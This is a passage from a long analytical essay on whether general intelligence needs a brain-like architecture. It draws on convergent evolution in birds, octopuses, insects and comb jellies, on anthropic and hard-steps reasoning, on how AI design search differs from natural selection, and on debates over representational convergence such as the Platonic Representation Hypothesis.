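So insects and vertebrates resemble each other in the plan of one module and its learning rule, even though they are more distantly related than birds and mammals. But that module handles associative learning, which flies can do. The resemblance doesn't show that general intelligence requires such a module, much less a brain-like plan for the whole system.

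### Comb jellies and the origin of neurons

All the animals discussed so far inherited neurons from a common ancestor, but comb jellies may not have. These transparent sea animals swim with rows of beating hairs and have a net of neurons but no brain. In 2014 Leonid Moroz and colleagues published the genome of a comb jelly called the sea gooseberry and found that its neurons apparently don't use serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine, common chemical signals in other animals. They proposed that comb jellies evolved neurons independently.

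The comb jelly's nervous system is also anatomically unusual. In 2023, Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues reconstructed part of a young comb jelly's nerve net and found that its neurons were fused into one continuous network. In other animals, neurons are separate cells that mostly communicate across synapses. The comb jelly does have synapses, but they connect the nerve net to other kinds of cells.

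Whether neurons evolved twice is an open question that depends partly on the animal family tree. Sponges have no neurons. If comb jellies split off from all other animals before sponges did, then either neurons evolved twice or the ancestors of sponges lost them. If sponges split off first, a single origin is more plausible, although placozoans, tiny flat animals without neurons, would probably still have had to lose theirs. In 2023 Darrin Schultz and colleagues compared which genes sit together on chromosomes and concluded that comb jellies split off first. In 2025 Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King combined several kinds of genetic evidence and concluded that sponges did.

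Even if neurons evolved twice, both lineages would have built them on features inherited from a common ancestor. Sponges have many of the genes that other animals use to build synapses. So do some single-celled relatives of animals, which use the genes for other purposes. The ancestor of all animals therefore had cells that could release chemicals and respond to them, whether or not it had neurons.

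If neurons evolved twice, once in comb jellies and once in other animals, the two kinds of cell would be physically alike, since both carry electrical signals over a distance and release chemicals at the end. That would suggest that animals are likely to evolve fast signalling cells once they are large and mobile. It would not be evidence about how to arrange such cells into an intelligent brain, because comb jellies never evolved one.

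### How much freedom evolution had

Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for building an intelligent brain, at least within vertebrates, and that beyond them "it's a wild west". The large-scale brain plans of birds, mammals and octopuses support her view. Birds and mammals separately developed intelligence through an enlarged pallium that receives signals from the thalamus. The octopus has neither a pallium nor a thalamus, and most of its neurons are outside its central brain.

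The limits on vertebrate brains may exist because few designs suit the task, or because vertebrates couldn't reach other good designs from the parts they inherited. For the brain's large-scale plan, the octopus is evidence for the second explanation, because it solves puzzles and escapes from tanks with a different plan. This evidence isn't conclusive, since an octopus may be less generally intelligent than a crow or a chimpanzee. Perhaps only the vertebrate plan allows more general intelligence than the octopus has, and no known invertebrate provides a test of that possibility.

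García-Moreno compares the repeated evolution of these circuits to the pyramids that people built independently in Egypt and South America. He says a pyramid is the most stable shape for a tall structure and a tower would fall. That is true for piled stone, but builders with steel frames can put up towers, and AI developers also work with different materials from those in brains.

Separately evolved brains do share some features, however. Insects, octopuses and vertebrates all have memory circuits that spread signals over many cells and then gather them again, and all change the strength of connections as they learn. The similarities are therefore clearest in small circuits and broad principles of learning. Similar arrangements of whole brains are found mainly among vertebrates, and shared ancestry could explain much of that similarity.

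| Lineages compared | Shared features | Differing features | Degree of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and mammals: DVR and neocortex | Chain of input, integrator and output neurons; types of inhibitory neuron | Embryonic origin, order of formation, most excitatory neurons, layers | Moderate: the circuit probably evolved separately, from many inherited parts |
| Birds and mammals: hyperpallium and neocortex | The same chain; embryonic region; some input neurons | Order of formation, layers | Low to moderate: partly inherited |
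| Octopuses and vertebrates | Spreading and gathering of signals in memory circuits; long-term potentiation | Location of most neurons, body maps, number of inputs per small cell, chemistry of potentiation | High for the circuits, low for the molecules |
| Insects and vertebrates: mushroom bodies and cerebellum | Spreading and gathering of signals; a teaching signal that weakens active connections | Size, position in the brain, source of the teaching signal | Probably high for the circuits, low for the molecules |
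| Comb jellies and other animals | Cells that carry electrical signals and release chemicals | Fused nerve net, chemical signals, no brain | Disputed: neurons may have evolved once or twice |

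## What a single case of human-level intelligence can show

Only one known lineage has reached human-level intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued from this case that human-level AI is feasible, since engineers can probably do what blind evolution did. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2012) identifies a gap in this reasoning. Anyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did evolve, however unlikely that was. Bostrom and others call this an observation selection effect.

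Shulman and Bostrom imagine two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and evolution follows it on most planets with life. In the other, intelligence requires so much luck that it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. Either way, every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, so we can't tell from this observation alone which possibility is real.

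The same problem does not arise for echolocation, because people could exist even if bats had never evolved it. Suppose one theory implies that echolocation exists on 1 per cent of planets with observers, and another that it exists on all of them. Finding it on Earth then favours the second theory by 100 to 1.

### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of a class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Our existence then favours neither of Shulman and Bostrom's possibilities, because all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved.

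Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour theories on which more observers exist, other things being equal. This favours easy evolution by about 10^1000 to 1, which would outweigh almost any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that the assumption has consequences many people reject. For example, anyone who gives a nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it.

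Baak and Snoek (2026) argue in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* that our existence is informative without this second rule. Following Daniel Whitmire, they say we should use the probabilities as they stood before life arose. If a coin has landed heads ten times, we judge whether it is fair by asking how likely that was beforehand, even though we already know the result. But someone watching the coin would also have seen any tails, whereas nobody would have been on Earth to record that intelligence had failed to evolve.

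Even if Baak and Snoek are right, their conclusion is weak. They infer with 95 per cent confidence that the expected number of communicating civilisations in the observable universe is more than 0.051. At that limit, we would expect only one civilisation in about 20 universes of this size.

### What crows, elephants and octopuses add

Convergent evolution gives better evidence. The selection effect guarantees that our ancestors took every step that intelligence requires, but not that any other lineage did. Crows, elephants and octopuses separately evolved complex learning, memory and tool use. Evolution therefore probably does not need extraordinary luck to get from a worm-like animal with a simple nervous system to the abilities of a crow.

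This leaves the earlier steps uncertain, such as the origin of neurons, which all these animals inherited from the same ancestor. That ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that was improbable but essential for later intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with eyes, which evolved many times but always use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had.

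The step from crow-level to human-level intelligence is also uncertain, since only the human lineage is known to have taken it. An animal's brain may work in a way that evolution cannot easily extend to human level, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess but is of little use for anything else.

In a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman listed three possibilities that fit the evidence:

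- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a worm-like ancestor.
- The step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to that of a human is hard.
- The common ancestor had a brain architecture that was unusually easy to extend, and observers exist only where evolution happened to produce one.

The third possibility matters most for architecture. In Shulman and Bostrom's account of how it might come about, nervous systems may arise readily, but the first kind to appear fills the niches and keeps out others. If most kinds lead to a dead end, observers evolve only on the few planets where the first kind did not. Crows and octopuses would then owe their intelligence partly to the same luck as we do.

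### The hard-steps debate

The timing of human evolution may also show how rarely intelligence evolves. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from it in 1983 that our origin required at least one "hard step", and he concluded that intelligent life is rare. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes a hard step as one "against the odds within the allowed time". Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, which is a large part of the time the planet can support life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to have appeared earlier. If it usually takes far longer than a planet has, it will often appear late on the few planets where it evolves at all.

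The economist Robin Hanson explained the mathematics with locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. In those successes, a lock that takes ten hours on average opens after about the same time as one that takes a million years, because both must have opened within the hour. Timing can therefore suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was.

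The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. About 80 per cent of the Earth's habitable period has passed, so if there were seven hard steps, only about 21 per cent of successful planets (0.8^7) would have finished this early. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, though that one step could still have been extremely improbable.

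Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) that there may have been no hard steps. People need air with more than half of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere reliably reached that level only about 400 million years ago. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, humans appeared less than a third of the way through the period in which they could live here, which is not late. But this timing doesn't rule out a hard step to humans, because a single hard step is equally likely to occur at any point in the available period.

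Mills and colleagues also question whether something that evolved only once must have been improbable. The first lineage to succeed may prevent others from following, by taking the available resources or changing the environment. Earlier lineages may also have succeeded and then died out without a trace. Biologists long thought, for example, that complex cells had only once turned captured bacteria into permanent structures for photosynthesis. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done so separately, between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of them.

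Humans may have blocked other species in the same way. Mills and colleagues point out that other animals have, to some degree, nearly all the separate abilities behind human technology, and that our species may have driven Neanderthals to extinction. But even a surviving Neanderthal civilisation would be little evidence about whether other brain designs work, because Neanderthals inherited much the same brain as we did.

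Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and it still has defenders. Robin Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, objects that they don't explain why the major changes in the history of life are roughly evenly spaced or why the universe looks empty. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the environment caused long delays. Adding 1.5 billion years of delay to the model reduces the best estimate from four hard steps to two or three. Watson still counts the origin of humans as a hard step, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

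Astronomers may be able to test part of this. Watson predicts that they will almost certainly find no planets where life has filled the air with oxygen, whereas Mills and colleagues expect such planets to be common. But the test covers much earlier steps, such as the origin of photosynthesis, so it would not show whether the step from apes to humans was hard.

The reassessment makes it riskier to infer from our uniqueness that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve. It doesn't support the idea that only a brain like ours could have produced that intelligence. If the first species to reach this level keeps others from doing so, we would see only one design, however many could have worked.

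### Difficulty and form

How hard intelligence is to find and what form it takes are separate questions. There could be one workable design that nearly every search reaches, or thousands that are all almost impossible to reach. Shulman and Bostrom say explicitly that the evolutionary argument for AI doesn't show whether engineers will follow evolution's path.

An example with invented numbers shows what would count as evidence about the form intelligence takes. One hypothesis is that only brain-like designs can produce human-level intelligence. The other is that ten designs can, and that evolution finds each of them equally often. The example assumes that intelligence is equally common under both, so the self-indication assumption favours neither.

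The human case does not favour either the hypothesis that only one design works or the hypothesis that ten do. We call a design brain-like because it resembles the one that evolution found here. If evolution had found another of the ten, its owners would have called that one brain-like. The first design found was therefore certain to count as brain-like on both hypotheses. The result would have favoured the one-design hypothesis only if someone had described the brain's design in advance, without having seen a brain. It would then have done so by 10 to 1, because evolution had only a one in ten chance of finding that design if ten work.

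Now suppose a second lineage independently reaches human-level intelligence and has the same design. The chance of this match is 100 per cent if only brain-like designs work and 10 per cent if ten designs do, so the match favours the first hypothesis by 10 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should give the first a probability of about 91 per cent.

Shared ancestry makes the match much less informative. Suppose the two lineages inherited so much from a common ancestor that they would match 60 per cent of the time even if ten designs work. The factor then falls from 10 to about 1.7 (1 divided by 0.6), and the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50 per cent to only about 63 per cent. More lineages descended from that ancestor may add little evidence, because the same inheritance could explain all their matches.

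A loose definition of "brain-like" has the same effect. If six of the ten designs count as brain-like, a second, independent lineage with a brain-like design would again favour the first hypothesis by only about 1.7 to 1.

A mismatch would be much stronger evidence than a match, because one human-level lineage whose design was clearly not brain-like would refute the first hypothesis. No known animal, not even the octopus, provides either result at human level.

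### Whether AI is a second case

A capable AI might seem to be the second lineage that the example requires. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that because brains and artificial networks have such different histories, similarities between their representations point to a constraint that acts on both. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), which compared more than 600 models with human brain activity, also refers to the "fundamentally different origins" of the two systems.

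But language models partly copy the minds behind their training text. In his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls them "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents".

*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* discusses a related objection, that brains and vision models become similar because they process similar images and solve similar tasks. Their similarity would still be convergent, just as it is for sharks and dolphins, which became similar by living in the same water. Similarity is less convergent when a model gets it by copying human text.

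How independent the two systems are therefore depends on the level at which we compare them. In a language model, similar behaviour and similar representations are weak evidence of convergence. If training on human text would produce such a match 95 per cent of the time even when ten designs work, the match favours the first hypothesis by a factor of only about 1.05. Architecture is more independent, because the text does not determine how engineers connect a network's parts. A match in architecture would therefore be stronger evidence, provided the engineers had not copied the feature from neuroscience.

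Copying tends to make systems more alike, so it is much less of a problem when the architectures differ. If an AI whose architecture is not brain-like has general intelligence, then brain-like architectures are not the only ones that work, even if the AI learned everything from people. This shows only that other architectures work for a search that can use human text, which is the kind of search AI developers are running.

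It is harder to tell whether such an architecture could have become intelligent without human text. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, conjecture that symbolic language was one of two exceptionally hard thresholds on the way to technological societies, the other being the genetic code. A code is useless without an interpreter, and in both cases the interpreter also depends on the code, so the two have to emerge together. They support the conjecture with a game-theoretic analysis. If they are right, language models did not have to cross the language threshold, because people had already crossed it. Evolution had to produce brains that could create a language, while developers need only a system that can learn one, and many more designs may be able to do that.

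## How the search for AI differs from natural selection

Even if intelligence requires much the same abilities everywhere, AI developers may search for it in a way that leads to different designs. "The search for AI" can mean three processes, not all of which can change an architecture.

### Three kinds of search

| Search | What varies | What decides which variants survive | How far one step can reach |
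|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes, which set a brain's wiring plan and learning rules | How many offspring the animal leaves | One or a few mutations to a working animal |
| Gradient descent | The weights of one network | Error on the training examples, or reward | A tiny change to every weight at once |
| Automated search over designs | Settings, layers or formulas that people allow to vary | How well each design performs after training | Any edit the program permits, within limits that people set |
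| Human research | Anything researchers can think of and build | Test results, cost, sales and other researchers' interest | A whole new module or learning rule |

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates in advance which way to shift each weight to reduce the error. Mutations arise without this information, and natural selection acts on them only once they have effects. Gradient descent can adjust billions of weights together, but it can't add a layer or replace the learning rule, so it can't rediscover the brain's architecture by itself. It may still divide a fixed network into regions with different jobs, such as vision and language.

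The distinction between architecture and learned content isn't perfectly sharp. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could learn a simple new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Gradient descent had produced this method of learning, which nobody had programmed.

An automated search over designs trains a network for each candidate design, compares the results and makes variants of the better ones. It can change the architecture, but each trial requires a full training run.

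Human researchers can make the largest jumps in design. "Attention Is All You Need", for example, introduced the transformer, which dropped the feedback loops of earlier language networks and relied on attention instead.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many AI researchers try to imitate human reasoning, a bias that could make AI humanlike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Designs also do better if they happen to suit the available chips, and there is no reason to expect this to favour brain-like ones.

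Customers also select among language models. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy writes that "commercial evolution" shapes them much more than biological evolution does. A model succeeds if it solves users' problems or wins their approval. It can be bad at counting the letters in a word and still succeed, whereas an animal that fails at one essential task may die.

### Engineers in evolution's place

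In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to the program that engineers write to set up and train a network, learning during a lifetime to the training run, and an adult's thinking to what the trained network does. Engineers take evolution's place in this comparison because they write the program, as evolution produced the genome. Byrnes rejects the comparison people often make between AI training and evolution, in which gradient descent corresponds to natural selection and the trained network to the brain.

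The comparison that Byrnes opposes has three ingredients:

- People write an outer program, such as gradient descent, which automatically searches for an inner program.
- The outer program does most of the real design work, so people don't know what principles the inner one works by.
- The inner program is the general intelligence, and it can work out the answer to a hard new question without further help from the outer one.

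He argues that developers won't create AGI by combining all three ingredients. Without the second, the search only tunes a design that people understand. Without the third, the system has to keep learning while people use it, as humans do. He finds both cases plausible.

His main reason is the computation each trial requires. Automated search works best for programs that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write. For example, a program that recognises trucks in pictures can run thousands of times a second and has to capture many details of how trucks look. A learning algorithm may need weeks on a supercomputer but rests on a few simple principles, so people are better placed to design it.

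A search that runs one month-long trial at a time gets 120 results in ten years. If each result shows only whether the latest change helped, the search gains at most 120 bits of information, which is enough to choose some settings but far too little to write a complex learning algorithm from scratch. Running many trials at once would speed this up but multiply the computing power needed.

Byrnes also expects a design found this way to run slowly. A network can imitate a computer's memory or a sorting program by multiplying large tables of numbers, but ordinary code does these jobs much faster. If a search had to invent several such parts inside one network, he thinks the result might be orders of magnitude slower than one designed by people. A commenter on the essay expected a slowdown of much less than tenfold, because developers can choose a network whose basic operations suit the chips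 it runs on.

Byrnes's doubts about the third ingredient look weaker now than in 2021. He thought that a model like GPT-3 could not build up much new knowledge without changing its weights. Language models have since become far more capable, although their weights still normally stay fixed while they run.

Byrnes nevertheless expects human designers to build something like a brain. In his simplified account, the cortex and thalamus learn to predict, the basal ganglia learn from reward, the hippocampus replays events, and the cerebellum stores the results of calculations for reuse. He thinks each part exists for a good design reason, and that most or all will have counterparts in a future AGI.

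Engineers do not share evolution's biases, so such a likeness would have to come mainly from the task or from copying. He also expects some developers to take ideas from brain anatomy.

### Could automated search do the design work?

The first objection in the comments was that Byrnes had ignored research on automated searches for learning algorithms, such as a 2021 study by Co-Reyes and colleagues. Their program searched for formulas to train reinforcement learning systems and arrived at temporal-difference learning. Animals seem to use this method too, so the program appears to have rediscovered one of the brain's learning methods.

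Byrnes replied that the search had chosen among at most 2^104 formulas, or 104 bits of design. Thousands of lines of human code surrounded the formula, and the researchers had deliberately made the search space wide enough to include existing methods. If people build a search space from parts they already know to be useful, and some of those parts resemble the brain's, a brain-like result partly reflects their choice, not just convergence.

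Another commenter doubted that the history of engineering is a good guide, arguing that no other field already relies so heavily on automated search and that trained networks had improved enormously with little change to the programs that train them. Byrnes accepted that such precedents are limited evidence. He also allowed that reaching AGI might take only a few more automated searches, though he doubted it.

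Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares how often learning changes a brain with how often evolution changes the genes. If a brain changes its connections only twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution adjusts the genes slightly once per generation, and nearly everything an animal learned is lost when it dies. Humans are an exception because culture passes on some of what they learn.

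To copy natural selection, developers would have to train vast numbers of networks, delete each one and keep only small improvements to the design. They get better results by putting most of their computing power into one large training run. Pope doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4's design and training used as much computing power as its final run. Developers may use more computing power for experiments now, but nobody trains millions of full-sized models to choose between designs.

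Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), notes that evolution can find clever refinements with almost no extra search, because it already tests millions of individuals over millions of generations. Developers can test far fewer designs but train each one extensively. AI architectures will therefore probably be simpler than the brain's, with more of their structure coming from learning.

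Pope thought AI systems might speed up AI research, and they now do a growing share of it. Handing research to them would not make the process resemble natural selection, because an AI that reads earlier work and plans its changes proposes designs much as a human researcher does. It could also learn researchers' habits from their papers and code.

### Limits on brains and on computers

The brain's design also reflects limits on what cells and bodies can do. Some of these limits apply to AI, some apply in a weaker form, and some don't apply.

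Energy limits both animal brains and AI systems, but the limit is much tighter for brains. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). One advanced AI chip can use several hundred watts, and developers connect thousands of them. A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy and also make movement and birth harder. Kokotajlo argues that evolution was therefore under strong pressure to find ways of getting the same abilities from a smaller brain. Simple artificial networks often develop neuron-like units when researchers penalize activity, so a search under less pressure to save energy may miss some of the brain's solutions.

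Long connections in a brain take up space and carry signals slowly, whereas any unit in a program can connect to any other. Byrnes suggests that a computer could look for useful relationships as it learned and add connections between distant modules much more freely than a brain can. Moving data between chips still takes time and energy, but engineers can spread a network over the chips in many ways, so distance restricts its wiring less than it restricts a brain's.

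Neurons are also slow, firing at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip goes through more than a billion cycles. A brain that has to react quickly must therefore do many things at once and use few steps in a row. Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that slowness lets the brain make full use of an enormous memory, and that an AI on equivalent hardware could not think much faster at the same clock rate. A reader objected that the hardware need not be equivalent, because people can enlarge a computer in ways that are impossible for a brain.

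Synapses are unreliable, whereas digital chips rarely make errors. But engineers often add noise by switching off random units in a neural network during training, which helps the network handle new inputs. Brains and neural networks may therefore both come to tolerate noise, though for different reasons.

Of the limits on natural selection, the small size of the genome has the closest counterpart in AI. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, and the neocortex has over 100 trillion synapses, which leaves less than one bit of genetic information per 12,500 synapses. Genes can't specify each connection, so they have to set general rules for growth and learning. The program that defines a large artificial network is also tiny compared with its trained weights. This favours general learning rules in both searches. However, developers can copy trained weights into a new model, while a newborn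 animal can't inherit its parents' synapses.

Brains have to learn from signals available near each synapse, but backpropagation does not have this restriction. This difference can change which circuit is best, as it did in the calculation about sparse wiring in the cerebellum and the fly's mushroom body.

Most AI systems have no body to keep alive, so they don't need circuits for heartbeat, hunger or temperature. A robot would need some of the abilities a body requires, such as balance and quick reactions, but it wouldn't have to regulate a body's chemistry. Kokotajlo suggests that most of the brain's complexity may be there to make the animal pursue survival and reproduction, and adds little to its abilities. If so, engineers who want only the abilities have little reason to reproduce that complexity.

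Animals also have to learn from the experience of one lifetime. A childhood ten times longer would give them more time to learn, but they might be eaten before it ended, so evolution favours instincts and fast learning. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read, but developers may face this limit again in tasks with few examples, such as running a company, where each mistake is expensive and the world changes before a slow learner has enough experience. Kokotajlo sketches this argument without accepting it, because planes succeeded without matching the energy efficiency of birds.

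If fast learning turns out to be necessary, AI developers may have a reason to rediscover part of the brain's architecture. Byrnes describes the hippocampus as a small memory that records an event at once and replays it so the cortex can gradually learn what matters. Some AI systems already learn from stored experiences in a similar way.

### Birds, balloons and planes

When engineers and evolution face the same physics under different limits, their designs can share a principle and one major part but differ in most other ways. For example, planes and birds both get lift from wings, but planes don't have feathers or wings that fold and flap, as *brains planes blimps and algorithms* points out. An engine-driven propeller pushes a plane forward, while a bird's wings provide both lift and thrust.

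Even the shared part is not a clear case of convergence, because the Wright brothers studied birds. By then, people had also been flying for more than a century in balloons, which float because they are lighter than the air they displace. No bird flies this way, so the first design engineers found was less like a bird than the later one.

Kokotajlo and an assistant collected data on early engines and found that powered flight came at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Engineers did not have to match birds in other ways. Early planes used far more energy than birds and needed prepared ground for take-off. Kokotajlo argues that with engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, even a crude frame with a rotor at each end could have flown. More power makes more designs workable, including simple ones that need more power than any animal could supply.

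He thinks the same may be true of intelligence. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a human brain were enough for human-level AI. Our brains would still look as they do, because evolution would have needed a smaller, more efficient design. The brain's complexity is therefore almost no evidence that general intelligence requires such complexity. This also weakens the argument's second premise, because a feature shared by several animal brains may be a way to save energy or space.

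Kokotajlo calls the flight example weak evidence about AI and would like someone to check whether flight was typical. Cameras, for instance, resemble eyes more than planes resemble birds, since cameras and eyes both use a lens. How much freedom engineers gain from extra resources depends on the problem, and nobody yet knows whether intelligence is more like flight or vision.

### Likeness where constraints overlap

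In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Victoria Bosch and colleagues propose a general theory of what makes systems alike, based on constraints. An Umwelt is the world as an organism perceives it, according to what it can sense and what matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us, but they can't see red. Bosch and colleagues extend the idea to artificial networks, whose Umwelt depends on their architecture, training data and objectives.

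Bosch and colleagues hypothesise that two systems develop similar representations where their constraints overlap. They expect many of the differences between systems to be systematic and useful. For example, a network that learns to tell dog breeds apart detects different features from one that learns to find tumours, but neither is a worse model of the world. They oppose the view that all capable systems approach one best representation of the world, and that differences between systems are errors that should shrink as the systems improve. The best-known version of this view is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

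Much of the evidence comes from animals. Bogong moths have visual neurons that act as a compass based on the stars, and some migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Mantis shrimps have 16 types of light receptor, while humans have three for colour. Even species that evolved in overlapping environments represent things differently. Closely related species also tend to have more similar brain connectivity, though this could result from inheritance as well as similar constraints.

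People's brains differ from one another too. Learning to read creates a brain region that responds to written words, and intensive childhood experience with Pokémon can create one that responds to Pokémon characters. Most vision networks with standard training rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, whereas people rely more on shape. Better performance doesn't always make a network more brain-like.

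This is evidence against the idea that every difference is an error, but weaker evidence against convergence among systems with the same information. Moths and people receive different signals, and Huh and colleagues accept that systems with different information can't reach the same representation. Bosch and colleagues also cite differences between networks that start from different random weights. These look more like path dependence than adaptation, since only the starting point differs.

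The hypothesis allows for some universal features. Sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation provide very different signals, but all can show an animal that something solid is in its way. Bosch and colleagues find it plausible that all animals share some basic features of this kind. They disagree with their opponents mainly about how many such features exist and how much they matter.

One explanation for the likeness between networks and human brains is what researchers have chosen to test. People take the photographs that vision networks learn from, name the categories, and choose architectures partly modelled on human vision. To find out how far the likeness extends, researchers would have to train many more networks on unfamiliar kinds of data, such as smells or echoes, with less familiar architectures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) similarly proposes separating structures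 of meaning that are invariant from those that arise because all our data come from human conditions on Earth.

Huh and colleagues offer an argument that could answer part of this. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer can serve a system that does many tasks. As AI becomes more general, it has to deal with objects, people, language and plans, just as humans do. The demands on it should therefore overlap more with those on us, and on Bosch's own theory that should make its representations more like ours. Huh and colleagues don't extend the argument to specialised systems, which can take shortcuts.

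Bosch and colleagues doubt that greater capacity would remove the differences, because a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still have a bee's body and needs. The bee comparison fits a general AI less well, since developers choose its tasks and often choose human work. But that choice also makes the resemblance less independent, because the machine gets its problems as well as its data from people.

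Giving an AI system more general tasks also leaves most of its physical limits unchanged. Any system that moves among solid objects needs some way to represent them, whether it runs on 20 watts or 20 megawatts, but only the 20-watt system has to save energy as strictly as a brain does. Growing generality is therefore a better reason to expect humanlike representations than to expect a brain-like architecture.

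## Whether hard tasks leave few solutions

Huh and colleagues argue that every extra task rules out some representations. Their argument draws on an old idea that if a problem has only a few solutions, separate searches will tend to find the same ones, even if the searches have different histories and biases. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used this idea to predict that people could talk with intelligent aliens.

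### Ideas with no simple alternatives

Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, gave two reasons why aliens would think in ways we could recognise. The first is economic, since every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials and so needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals. The second, which he called the sparseness principle, is that some useful ideas have no simple alternatives, so any mind that tries simple ideas before complicated ones will come across them.

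Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow explored this with Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols by following a list of rules. They listed the possible machines one by one and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one longer, over and over, which is a form of counting. Minsky concluded that any machine that counts in a truly different way must be far more complicated, so a search that starts with simple machines would find ordinary counting many times before it found an alternative.

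Simple machines offer little variety because there are few of them. In one common format, there are 64 Turing machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and nearly 17 million with three.

Arithmetic also resists small changes. Suppose someone tries to remove the number 4 and decides that 2 plus 2 is 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. The changes spread until the new system is ordinary arithmetic with different names for the numbers.

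Minsky called his own arguments very weak. He worked through only the case of arithmetic and suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals are similar. He also thought the argument might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings are still concerned with survival and control of their surroundings. Even if he was right, minds can share an idea without sharing an architecture, just as a child and a pocket calculator can both add despite being built differently.

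### The contravariance principle

In 2024 the philosopher Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, whose group had compared deep networks with the visual system, published a related idea called the contravariance principle. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer and more alike its solutions are. For example, far more networks can tell a square from a circle on a plain grey background than can sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories.

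Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if everything that can do the first can also do the second. The harder task then cannot have more solutions, which makes this part of the principle true by definition. The definition can't rank most pairs of tasks, such as playing chess and translating French, but it does make general intelligence harder than any single task it includes.

Even if a hard task has few solutions, they may not be alike. The equation x² = 10,000 has only two solutions, 100 and −100, but they are much further apart than the infinitely many solutions of 0 < x < 1. The principle therefore needs evidence, or a proof, that solutions to hard tasks also resemble one another.

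### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues extend the idea to networks that learn different tasks from different kinds of data. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that the representations of capable networks are converging on one statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this comparison, pictures and sentences are different shadows of the same events.

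The researchers tested the hypothesis on about a thousand Wikipedia pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and they did the same for each caption with a language model. The alignment score is the average fraction of items that the two lists share. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, as did better vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, so the lists shared fewer than two of their ten items on average. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

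In a separate comparison of 78 vision models with various architectures and training methods, the models that did well on more tasks were more alike. Huh and colleagues suggest that size contributes too, because a larger network can get closer to the best representation, if there is one, and may have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events, where pictures and words each record every event without losing anything. In that world, some learning methods arrive at a representation in which the similarity of two items depends only on how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Because pictures and words record the same events, they lead to the same similarities. In real data, the representations that networks learn from text and from which colours appear together in photographs both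 arrange colours roughly as people perceive them. But most real data fall short of the ideal, since no caption records everything in a picture.

### Retests of the hypothesis

Part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that many similarity scores rise with the number of units in a layer, even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer networks give 900 chances for a lucky match, and deeper networks give more.

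To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the comparison, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. On measures that compare all the items at once, most of the trend disappeared. On one standard measure of this kind, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on which items are close neighbours.

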